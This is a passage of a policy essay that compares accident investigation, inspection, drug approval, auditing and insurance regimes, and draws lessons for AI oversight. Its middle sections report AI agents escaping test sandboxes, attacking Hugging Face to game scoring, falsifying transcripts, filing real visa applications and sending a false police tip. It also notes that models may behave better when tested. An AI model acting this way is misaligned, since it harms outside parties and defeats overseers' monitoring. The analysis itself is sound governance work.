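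Reporting had therefore worked better than the follow-up. Controllers and others filed 520 confidential reports about the airport between 2011 and August 2023, and controllers told investigators they were comfortable using the reporting system. But the FAA ran the tower, held the data and decided where the route went, and it did not have to answer the controllers. The NTSB found that the probable causes included the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review routes and data, and its failure to act on recommendations. The FAA would have been very unlikely to say this so plainly about itself, which is good evidence for keeping the investigator separate from the agency.

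The board's independence did not give it power over the FAA, however. After a 2019 collision between two sightseeing planes in Alaska, the board recommended that air-tour operators in busy areas carry equipment that receives position signals from nearby aircraft and warns the pilot. In November 2024, two months before the Washington crash, the FAA declined to require it. The requirement would not have covered the jet, but a simulation showed that similar equipment would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, compared with 19 seconds for the system on board.

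### How much credit investigation deserves

According to newmobility.news, Barnett attributes the long fall in deaths mainly to technology, such as systems that warn pilots of a possible collision. Better engines, radar, weather forecasts and simulator training also helped. If these would have spread just as fast without investigators, the case for copying accident investigation would be much weaker.

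Some safety technologies probably would not have been widely adopted without an accident. Collision-avoidance equipment existed before most airliners carried it, and Congress made it compulsory in 1987, the year after a midair collision over Cerritos, California. An analyst who attributes the lives saved to the equipment alone overlooks the accident's role in getting it installed. An analyst could also give investigations too much credit, because an investigator can recommend a device only if engineers know how to build it.

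Barnett and Reig Torra found that in 2018–2022 the death risk per boarding in the countries with the worst records was about 36 times the risk in the safest group. Aircraft design can't explain most of that gap, because airlines everywhere buy many of the same models from the same few manufacturers. The comparison shows that institutions and money matter, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from investigation, because the safest countries have better airports, maintenance and training as well as better investigators.

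A 39-fold improvement in deaths per boarding is a little over five successive halvings. Even if investigation and near-miss reporting account for only one of these, deaths per boarding would be twice as high without them. One halving seems plausible given the number of rules that began with an accident report, but it is a guess, because no study isolates the effect.

The Washington case doesn't settle the matter either. Near misses along the same stretch of river were recorded for years without any change to the route. Then a fatal crash led to an independent investigation, and the route was closed within seven weeks of the crash. Someone could reasonably argue that the route was closed because 67 people died, and that the board only explained why closing it was necessary. The case does show that collecting reports of near misses achieves little unless somebody has to respond to them.

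### What the method needs

Aviation suits this kind of learning unusually well. Small failures are common, so there were thousands of close encounters near Washington to study before the one collision. Investigators can use flight recorders after a crash and interview the crews after a near miss. Airlines fly many copies of a few designs, so a lesson from one aircraft usually applies to others.

The method also needs time to correct a fault before it causes another accident. A rough calculation shows why:

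expected repeats = accidents per year × years needed to find and fix the cause

Investigating an accident can prevent a repeat only if the fault is fixed before it causes another accident. If a fault causes one crash every five years and takes a year to fix, an average of 0.2 more crashes will happen before the fix is ready. If twenty times as many machines have the fault, that average rises to four. Even in aviation, the fix sometimes comes too late, as when a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first. AI developers can put thousands of copies of a model to work within days, so they would need to find and fix faults much faster than aviation does. Faster fixes don't help, however, if people can't recover from the first accident.

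### Who has to report an AI incident

Governments have begun to require AI developers to report safety incidents. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026). Developers normally have 15 days to report after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code sets deadlines of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

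These laws mainly cover serious harm, so a near miss can fall outside them. SB 53, for example, treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. This is probably why Pho (2026) is headlined *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. A similar rule in aviation would have excluded the 2013 escape near Washington.

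Federal guidance in the United States is broader but weaker. In October 2026, three agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training or testing of advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the firm is harmed. The guidance also defines a control near miss and gives developers channels for reporting both. A White House task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but in mid-October it was still designing the process for doing so.

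### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 exposed the gap in California's law. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software when some of them escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could get a passing score anyway.

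OpenAI learned late that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it said so publicly the next day.

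Near misses preceded this breach too. In the weeks before it, OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI was also running these tests without the guardrails it uses on its public products, which its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. As at the Washington airport, the responsible organisation already had much of what it needed to prevent the accident.

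Hugging Face published a technical account in July. OpenAI released a 37-page report on 26 August. The same day, METR, which tests the abilities of AI agents, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, released a 91-page joint report. The joint report was a serious attempt at outside investigation, but the investigators were in a much weaker position than the NTSB.

| | NTSB, Washington collision | METR and Redwood, Hugging Face attack |
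|---|---|---|
| Basis for investigating | Act of Congress | OpenAI's invitation |
| Who set the scope | The board | OpenAI, in an agreement with the investigators |
| Evidence | Subpoena power | What OpenAI chose to share |
| Control over publication | The board | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Proposed remedies | The FAA must answer recommendations | Outside the scope |

Legal power does not guarantee cooperation. Homendy complained that the FAA repeatedly failed to give the board information it had requested. OpenAI was more forthcoming than its terms required. It first offered METR two days on its premises, then invited the investigators back twice and gave them a fuller set of records after they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR said that OpenAI had made no undisclosed redactions of information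 important to METR's conclusions.

A harder problem is that METR needs companies to keep inviting it. It acknowledged in a footnote that a report might discourage other developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this concern had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but the NTSB doesn't face the same pressure because it doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate a crash. One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* (2026), blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted the law to require NTSB-level access after sufficiently serious incidents.

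It is unclear whether anyone could have used an AI law to compel OpenAI to hand over the evidence. California's law did not cover the event. The EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models only from August 2026, and its powers may not cover the model that led the attack, an internal prototype that OpenAI had never put on the market. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR thinks a thorough inquiry would require investigators to run the models themselves, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the behaviour.

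METR received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, which is much more than a cockpit recorder captures. But the transcripts were less trustworthy than a flight recorder's data because the agents had tried to falsify them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. For more capable systems, investigators would need logs that the system under investigation cannot change.

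OpenAI says that it has tightened the isolation of its test environments and now monitors its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely. In its report, it also promises regular security testing and a more centralised response to incidents. These measures are sensible, but the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of them because the METR investigation did not examine them. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report also left out the instructions that the agents had received.

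### Whether other firms learned from it

Anthropic has had incidents like OpenAI's. It said in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). In October it disclosed more cases, which Hoefer describes. One model was supposed to fill in a practice government form, but it found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Another sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

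There is some evidence of shared learning. Both firms published accounts that competitors could read, and the federal guidance on training and testing followed soon after the October disclosures. In August OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, which would have applied a lesson from its own failure to the whole industry. However, some of the visa applications came in August, after both firms had publicly described agents acting outside their tests. Even Anthropic's own experience in July did not prevent a related failure at the company. None of these accounts describes an outside body that compared the incidents and told every developer what to fix, as the FAA can do when it finds a fault in one type of aircraft.

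The dates also suggest that a reporting deadline would solve only part of the problem. Anthropic's model sent the false police tip in July, but the company did not detect it until late September, and the police heard about it in early October. OpenAI went public one day after it found evidence of its agents' role. In both cases, most of the delay came before the firm knew what had happened, and California's 15-day deadline starts only then. A duty to monitor would do more to shorten that delay, if the alarms are good enough for people to take seriously. According to research that the NTSB cited, an estimated 81–87% of conflict alerts in air traffic control were nuisance alerts, and so many of them may dull controllers' response to the ones that matter.

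Hoefer also warns that a frank report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as an engineer. A bill introduced in Congress in November 2026 would partly address this by creating a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* (2026), the board would look for root causes and recommend measures but would not assign civil or criminal liability. This protection would be weaker than aviation's unless the law also kept the board's findings out of lawsuits. The board would also be part of the government's cybersecurity agency, so it might have to judge that agency's own advice, much as the FAA would if it investigated its own control towers.

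## Approval, inspection and insurance by outsiders

An accident board usually has to wait for something to go wrong, and then it can only recommend changes. Some outsiders have more power because a firm must satisfy them before it can do business. A licensing agency can keep a product off the market, an inspector can withhold the certificate a ship needs to sail, and an insurer can refuse to cover a dangerous machine. These checks work only if the outsider can tell a safe product from a dangerous one and has good reason to report honestly. The history of steam boilers shows how much the second condition matters.

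### Two steamboat laws

Boiler explosions on American steamboats killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848, according to an estimate cited in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). Alabama required inspections in 1826 and several states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* notes that these laws applied only to travel within each state.

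Congress passed the first federal steamboat safety law, *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, in 1838. Under the act, a boat's owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector and paid the inspector $5 to examine the boiler. The inspector had to be skilled and have no interest in making boilers, but the law prescribed no test. Langlois and colleagues point out that this fee was the inspector's only income from the work, and that inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent. The act also made negligence that killed someone a form of manslaughter. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M is the latest in a series of marine regulatory systems* (2018) counts 18 prosecutions in ten years and nine convictions, most of which ended in fines.

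In 1852 Congress amended the law to change who chose, paid and supervised the inspectors. Local officials now chose them, subject to the Treasury's approval. Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year, depending on the size of the boat, but the money went to the customs office, and the government paid the inspectors a salary. Nine supervising inspectors travelled around re-inspecting boats and reported negligent colleagues, whom the Treasury could dismiss. An owner whose boat failed inspection could not take it to another board until he had fixed the faults.

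The act also required inspectors to test each high-pressure boiler once a year by pumping water into it at one and a half times its permitted working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split rather than explode.

The figures below cover the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi and its tributaries. They are calculated from the accident rates and mileage estimates that Langlois and colleagues published.

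| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1834–1838 | 53 | 634 | 22.8 | 273 |
| 1839–1843 | 39 | 316 | 10.0 | 81 |
| 1848–1852 | 69 | 899 | 8.1 | 106 |
| 1853–1857 | 29 | 232 | 2.3 | 19 |

Boats were getting safer anyway, so comparing explosion rates before and after a law overstates the law's effect. The rate fell by 71% after the second law, but it also fell by 56% after the first, which hardly anyone credits with making boats safer.

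Langlois and colleagues tested whether the explosion rate shifted after each law, controlling for the trend over time, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. The 1838 law made no detectable difference. After the 1852 law, there were about 65% fewer explosions than the model would otherwise predict. This effect disappeared when the researchers pretended that the law had passed in 1848 or 1850, so a gradual improvement is a less likely explanation.

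Other changes could explain part of the drop. Pumps that could feed a boiler while the boat was docked spread just before 1852, and in 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report on why boilers explode. In 1853 the explosion rate was more than three-quarters below the rate projected from the earlier trend, but by 1860 it was only about two-fifths below. Langlois and colleagues suspect that government research did more for safety than regulation did. Given the timing, the 1852 law still likely had a substantial effect, though 65% may be too high.

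The counts are decent for the period, because they draw on shipping directories as well as newspapers. Other counts vary widely. The Waterways Journal gives at least 70 explosions and more than 600 deaths for 1841–1848, while the data from Langlois and colleagues imply 85 explosions and 668 deaths on the western rivers alone. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes more than 700 deaths to seven explosions in the eight months before the act. The western rivers had only 238 explosion deaths in the whole of 1852, so the entry may include fires and collisions. People at the time also disagreed about how safe steamboats were under the new law. In Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, a supporter claimed that no passenger had died on the Mississippi system since January 1853, while *Steamboat Accidents*, in the same magazine, complained of a great many accidents under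 the law.

Two later events show the limits of inspection. The Treasury introduced a controversial safety device, the Evans guard, and the engineers who had to use it revolted (Bernhardt 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*). Then, in 1865, the steamboat *Sultana* exploded after a hasty boiler repair, with more than 2,000 people on board, several times its legal capacity. An annual certificate could not protect passengers from what the crew did between inspections.

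### Insurers and the boiler code

The 1852 law did not cover factory boilers. In 1869, Scientific American complained in *Boiler Explosions* that there was almost no official inspection of boilers on land. Private companies did some of the inspecting instead. *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an actuarial paper by Fitch from about 1916, traces the business to an English association that began inspecting boilers in 1855 without insuring them. Another English company added an insurance policy in 1859, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866.

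An insurer that must pay for boiler explosions saves money by finding defects first. According to Fitch, insurers spent about half of all premium income on inspection. Between 1906 and 1915, inspectors found 1,685,920 defects, of which 184,240 were dangerous. Fitch did not compare insured boilers with uninsured ones, so his figures don't show how many explosions the inspectors prevented. Careful owners may also have been more likely to buy insurance. Fitch noted that locomotive boilers, most of them uninsured, had a very bad record, and that explosions seemed to fall after a federal commission began approving their design and inspection. But locomotive boilers also get harder use than boilers in basements, which may partly explain their bad record.

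National counts of boiler explosions don't show whether insurance made boilers safer. HSB, as the Hartford company is now known, says in its own history that explosions happened almost every four days in the 1850s, or about 90 a year. Hartford's records for 1880, which appear in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, list 170 explosions and 259 deaths. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), gives 159 explosions for the same year. *Steam*, a handbook on boilers, gives 198 for 1887 and notes that many went unrecorded. The count rose while insurance spread, but industry was also installing boilers very quickly, and without knowing how many were in use, we can't tell whether the risk per boiler fell.

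Inspectors also had trouble finding hidden faults. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The usual explanation is a crack hidden where two plates overlapped. The remedy for that kind of fault is a better design. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* describes how the disaster led Massachusetts to set up a Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. ASME followed with a national code in 1915.

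Industry had a large part in writing the code. Invention & Technology reports that the president of a boiler company proposed it, and that volunteers from manufacturers, users and government agencies maintained it. Industry's involvement could have weakened the rules, but manufacturers also stood to gain from a single standard accepted across state lines. States then made the code compulsory, so even firms that had helped write it had to obey it. ASME says 49 of the 50 states have adopted parts of the code and calls the code's safety record outstanding. However, it gives no accident counts from before and after the code was adopted, and better steel and welding surely also improved safety.

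### Proof before sale

Drug regulation shifts the burden of proof to the manufacturer, which has to show that a medicine works and is acceptably safe before selling it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the medicine stays off the market.

The main historical case is thalidomide, a sedative that the German company Grünenthal began selling in 1957. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, often with missing or shortened limbs. In 1960, the Merrell company applied to sell it in the United States. Under a 1938 law, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge of the application, kept asking for better safety data until the damage in Europe became known and Merrell withdrew its application. Merrell had meanwhile sent millions of tablets to American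 doctors for loosely supervised trials. At least 17 affected babies were born in the United States.

In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug works, and made sale depend on the FDA's explicit approval. It also tightened control over trials on people. A modern drug normally goes through these steps:

1. The firm tests it in the laboratory and on animals, and gives the FDA 30 days to object to human trials.
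2. In phase 1, a few dozen people take it, mainly to find a safe dose.
3. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, to see whether it seems to work.
4. In phase 3, several hundred to several thousand patients take part, usually with a comparison group.
5. The FDA reviews the results, and monitoring continues after approval.

The stages limit how many people a bad drug can hurt before someone notices, but they can miss rare side effects. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in a trial of 3,000 people, so monitoring has to continue after the drug goes on sale.

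Thalidomide is weaker evidence for the 1962 law than people often assume, because Kelsey kept the drug off the American market under the old law. The new law's largest addition was a requirement to prove that drugs work, and thalidomide did work as a sedative. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against this requirement in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell from about 40 before the law to about 16 after. He estimated that patients lost much more from missing or delayed drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Regulators also have a reason to be too slow, because patients harmed by an approved drug can appear on television, while patients who die waiting for one usually never learn that it would have helped.

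Defenders of the law have two good replies. The first is that the number of new drugs was already falling before 1962, and fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had not passed a similar law. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. If Britain is a fair comparison, roughly half of the proportional decline had other causes, but the law could still have halved the productivity of research.

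The other reply is that many of the missing drugs may not have been worth having. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962, it judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Peltzman thought that doctors soon stopped prescribing useless drugs anyway. Who is right therefore depends on how quickly doctors learn from experience, and learning is difficult when patients often recover without treatment. The law probably both kept out many useless drugs and delayed some valuable ones, but neither side's figures show which effect was larger.

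Congress later reduced the delay by charging firms review fees, which have paid for additional FDA staff since 1992. Reviews have become much faster. Critics worry that this makes the agency dependent on the industry, but a company cannot choose its reviewer or get its money back if the agency rejects its application.

### When the manufacturer checks itself

New aircraft also need approval before sale, but the FAA lets manufacturers do much of the checking. About 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work on the agency's behalf, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. Delegation is attractive because the people who know an aircraft best work for the company that built it. Regulators delegated work for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation does not always fail.

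Outside approval failed with the 737 MAX. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. During development, the company made the software much more powerful, but key FAA officials did not know about the change. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave the software out of pilots' manuals. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

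A House of Representatives committee found in its final report in 2020 that some Boeing employees with FAA duties had known of safety concerns and had not passed them on. In an internal survey from 2016, 39% of the employees who did this work said they had experienced potential undue pressure. Boeing chose and paid these employees and controlled their careers. The FAA was supposed to check their work, but it lacked the staff and often the information to do so.

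After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The delegation was therefore only part of the problem, because the FAA had both the power to ground the aircraft and a reason to do so. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the agency more control over whom manufacturers appoint and by prohibiting interference with those appointees' work.

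### What randomised trials found

The Boeing and steamboat cases suggest that it matters who chooses, pays and checks the inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this directly in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to new rules and left the rest under the existing ones.

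Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Technical staff repeated a random 20% of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so a lack of skill cannot explain the false reports. The factories also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution varies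 between factories), and the dirtiest factories reduced it most.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each of them contributed. The repeated measurements probably mattered a lot, because an auditor who falsifies many readings is likely to get caught. If staff recheck a random 20% of readings, the chance that they recheck at least one of *n* false ones is:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

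If a random 20% of readings are rechecked, the chance of catching at least one false reading is 89% when there are ten, but only 20% when there is one. A firm with one large audit a year would therefore need most of that audit rechecked to get the same effect.

More frequent inspections do not always improve compliance much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a separate trial in Gujarat in which the same researchers doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen factories. Compliance rose only slightly. The additional inspections were random, so they found fewer of the extreme polluters than the regulator's officials did using their own judgement.

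Random safety inspections reduced workplace injuries in California. The state's workplace-safety agency chooses some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. There was no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales. The inspectors were public employees who could impose fines, so these results support state inspection more than they support private audits.

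Smoke and workplace injuries are common and fairly easy to measure, so the trials can't show that outside checks prevent rare disasters. They do provide strong evidence that auditors tell the truth more often when the firm can't choose and pay them. Because that result is about auditors' incentives, it should carry over to other industries better than the exact percentages.

### Who would audit an AI developer

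Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and developers must show that they meet the standard. Public or independent inspectors then check that they continue to meet it. AI, by contrast, relies mainly on firms governing themselves.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed plan for changing this. It proposes *third-party audits*, which are examinations of a company's safety by experts it does not employ. These would cover the whole company, including its security, its unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions. The plan sorts audits into four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second,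 which the plan recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more confidential information and must take less on trust. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose that they disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job with a developer. Standard contracts would stop developers from seeking out a lenient auditor. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. But they leave open how to end the practice of developers paying their own auditors, and ask others to explore alternatives urgently. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI, which would gain from more demand for audits.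 This is a reason to want someone else to settle the payment question, though not to reject the plan.

The table puts this plan and the European Union's rules next to the older cases.

| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | A judge, when the owner applies | Owner, directly | Nobody |
| Steamboats, 1852 | Public officials | Owner, through the customs office | Supervising inspectors |
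| 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | A small FAA office |
| Gujarat, new rules | Chance | A central fund | Staff who repeat measurements |
| Brundage and colleagues' plan | Developer, under rules against shopping around | Unsettled | A new oversight body |
| EU evaluations | European Commission | European Commission | EU courts |

The EU comes closest to the Gujarat design. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, and to evaluate them itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and in serious cases it can restrict a model or remove it from the European market. However, developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Commission also needs experts who can judge the models well, and developers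 are competing to hire the same people. Under the EU's voluntary code, developers are still responsible for most routine evaluations, so the Commission's independent experts are more like a recheck than a regular audit.

American states have considered several ways to involve outsiders. Illinois's SB 315, for example, addresses outside audits of frontier AI developers. Mandatory audits would improve on voluntary testing, but the Gujarat factories were also legally required to be audited, and their auditors mostly reported what the factories wanted. To avoid the same result, an audit law needs rules on how auditors are chosen and paid and how their work is rechecked.

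California's SB 813 proposed a market in private regulators. In an early version, the attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would get some protection against lawsuits. The attorney general could keep these organisations in check by withdrawing their approval. But if developers can choose among several organisations, each has a reason to be the easiest to satisfy, and the legal protection makes an easy certificate more valuable. AB 1405, also from California, would do less and carry less risk. It would require AI auditors to register with the state and give people a way to report their misconduct. This would help catch bad auditors after the fact, but developers would still choose and pay their own auditors.

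The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 also calls for an external auditor. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, from the Associated Press, describes the accord as voluntary, so a company could drop an auditor who reports problems, or leave the accord. The accord fails the Gujarat test for the same reason as the steamboat law of 1838, unless someone outside the companies gets the power to choose the auditor and act on the findings.

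Even a fully independent auditor would face problems that boiler inspectors did not. Only a few organisations have the skills to audit frontier AI, so assigning them at random would do little to separate them from developers who are also their long-term clients. A model may also detect a test and behave better during it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models. They recommend automatic monitoring between full audits, and letting an audit lapse when the facts behind it change. The *Sultana* had a simpler version of this problem, because its boiler had been patched since its last inspection.

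### Insurance, and losses too large to insure

Insurance seems to solve the problem of auditors who go easy on the companies they inspect, because an insurer that overlooks a danger loses its own money. But many insurers have responded to AI by trying to avoid covering it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses to exclude claims involving generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions. They also suggest that governments buy AI only from developers whose insurance explicitly covers its risks.

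Exclusions can be useful if they force a firm to buy special cover, because the new insurer will want to inspect what it covers. A few companies now sell such cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, for example, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits, much as Hartford combined insurance with boiler inspections. These policies mainly cover ordinary failures at firms that use AI, such as a customer-service agent giving costly wrong advice, so claims on them will provide little evidence about the worst a frontier model might do.

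Fitch ran into this limit with boilers. He thought that insurers could no more predict the timing and cost of a catastrophic explosion than of an earthquake, and that the wisest course was to provide the best possible inspections. But an insurer has a reason to inspect only for losses that it would have to pay. Suppose an AI system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the developer has a policy that pays up to $300 million:

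expected damage = 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

expected payout = 0.001 × $300 million = $300,000 a year

Preventing the disaster would be worth up to $100 million a year to society, but only $300,000 a year to the insurer. The limit in this example is realistic. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source said the real figure was much lower.

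That limit can be raised, as it was for nuclear power. When the first commercial reactors were planned in the 1950s, private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, far less than a bad accident could cost. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators of large reactors to buy the available insurance, committed the government to cover up to $500 million more, and capped total liability. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with an industry pool. Operators now buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion.

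In the example above, $16 billion of cover would give those who pay a much stronger reason to look for danger, by raising the expected payout to $16 million a year, though this is still well short of $100 million. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at about ten times what the American pool could pay. Critics of the Price-Anderson Act see the cap as a subsidy, since the public bears the risk above it. Supporters reply that there would have been no nuclear industry without the cap. That argument would apply poorly to AI, because firms are already building the technology without such a cap.

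*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts that the two technologies differ greatly, but argues that comparing them can be useful even when it shows that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Cristian Trout, whose work she reviewed, proposes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that frontier developers be liable up to a limit for certain catastrophes, even if no one proves negligence, and that the law require them to insure against this liability.

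His proposal would give insurers a reason to inspect AI developers, but some features of the nuclear industry would be hard to copy. The reactor pool works because many reactors share the bill and each stays in one place, under a known operator who can lose their licence. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers to share a bill, and a disaster large enough to trigger it might also bankrupt some of them. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can run it, and insurers have no known operator to inspect. American reactor operators also need a federal licence in addition to the insurance that Price-Anderson requires, so the government can refuse a reactor that an insurer would be willing to cover.

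## Safety culture and mutual oversight within an industry

An inspector sees a ship or a factory for a few days a year. The rest of the time, safety depends on the people who work there. *Safety culture* means the shared habits in an organisation that lead people to follow the rules, report problems and stop unsafe work. In some industries, rival firms also press one another to be careful, because a disaster at one firm hurts them all.

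### Submarines and signed proof

The American submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003), *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. The boat had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. At its last maintenance, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the boat. Of these, 14% were substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints on the boat if the sample was typical. The Navy thinks that at least one joint burst and flooded the engine room. Salt water then shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air pipes needed to empty the ballast tanks and raise the boat.

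Within two months of losing the submarine USS Thresher in 1963, the US Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that covers only keeping water out of a submarine and getting a flooded one back to the surface. For every part that matters to either, workers must produce and sign records such as weld forms and pressure-test results. If a record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, however good it was. Anyone who later opens a certified system must document the job and show that the system meets the standard again.

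SUBSAFE also splits authority between three offices. Programme managers look after cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the engineering standards and decides on exceptions, and a safety office runs the audits. All three take part in certifying each boat, and any of them can halt certification until the problem is resolved. A programme manager who is running late therefore cannot waive a rule to catch up. Auditors sample the work on each boat and also examine the shipyards, the fleet and headquarters.

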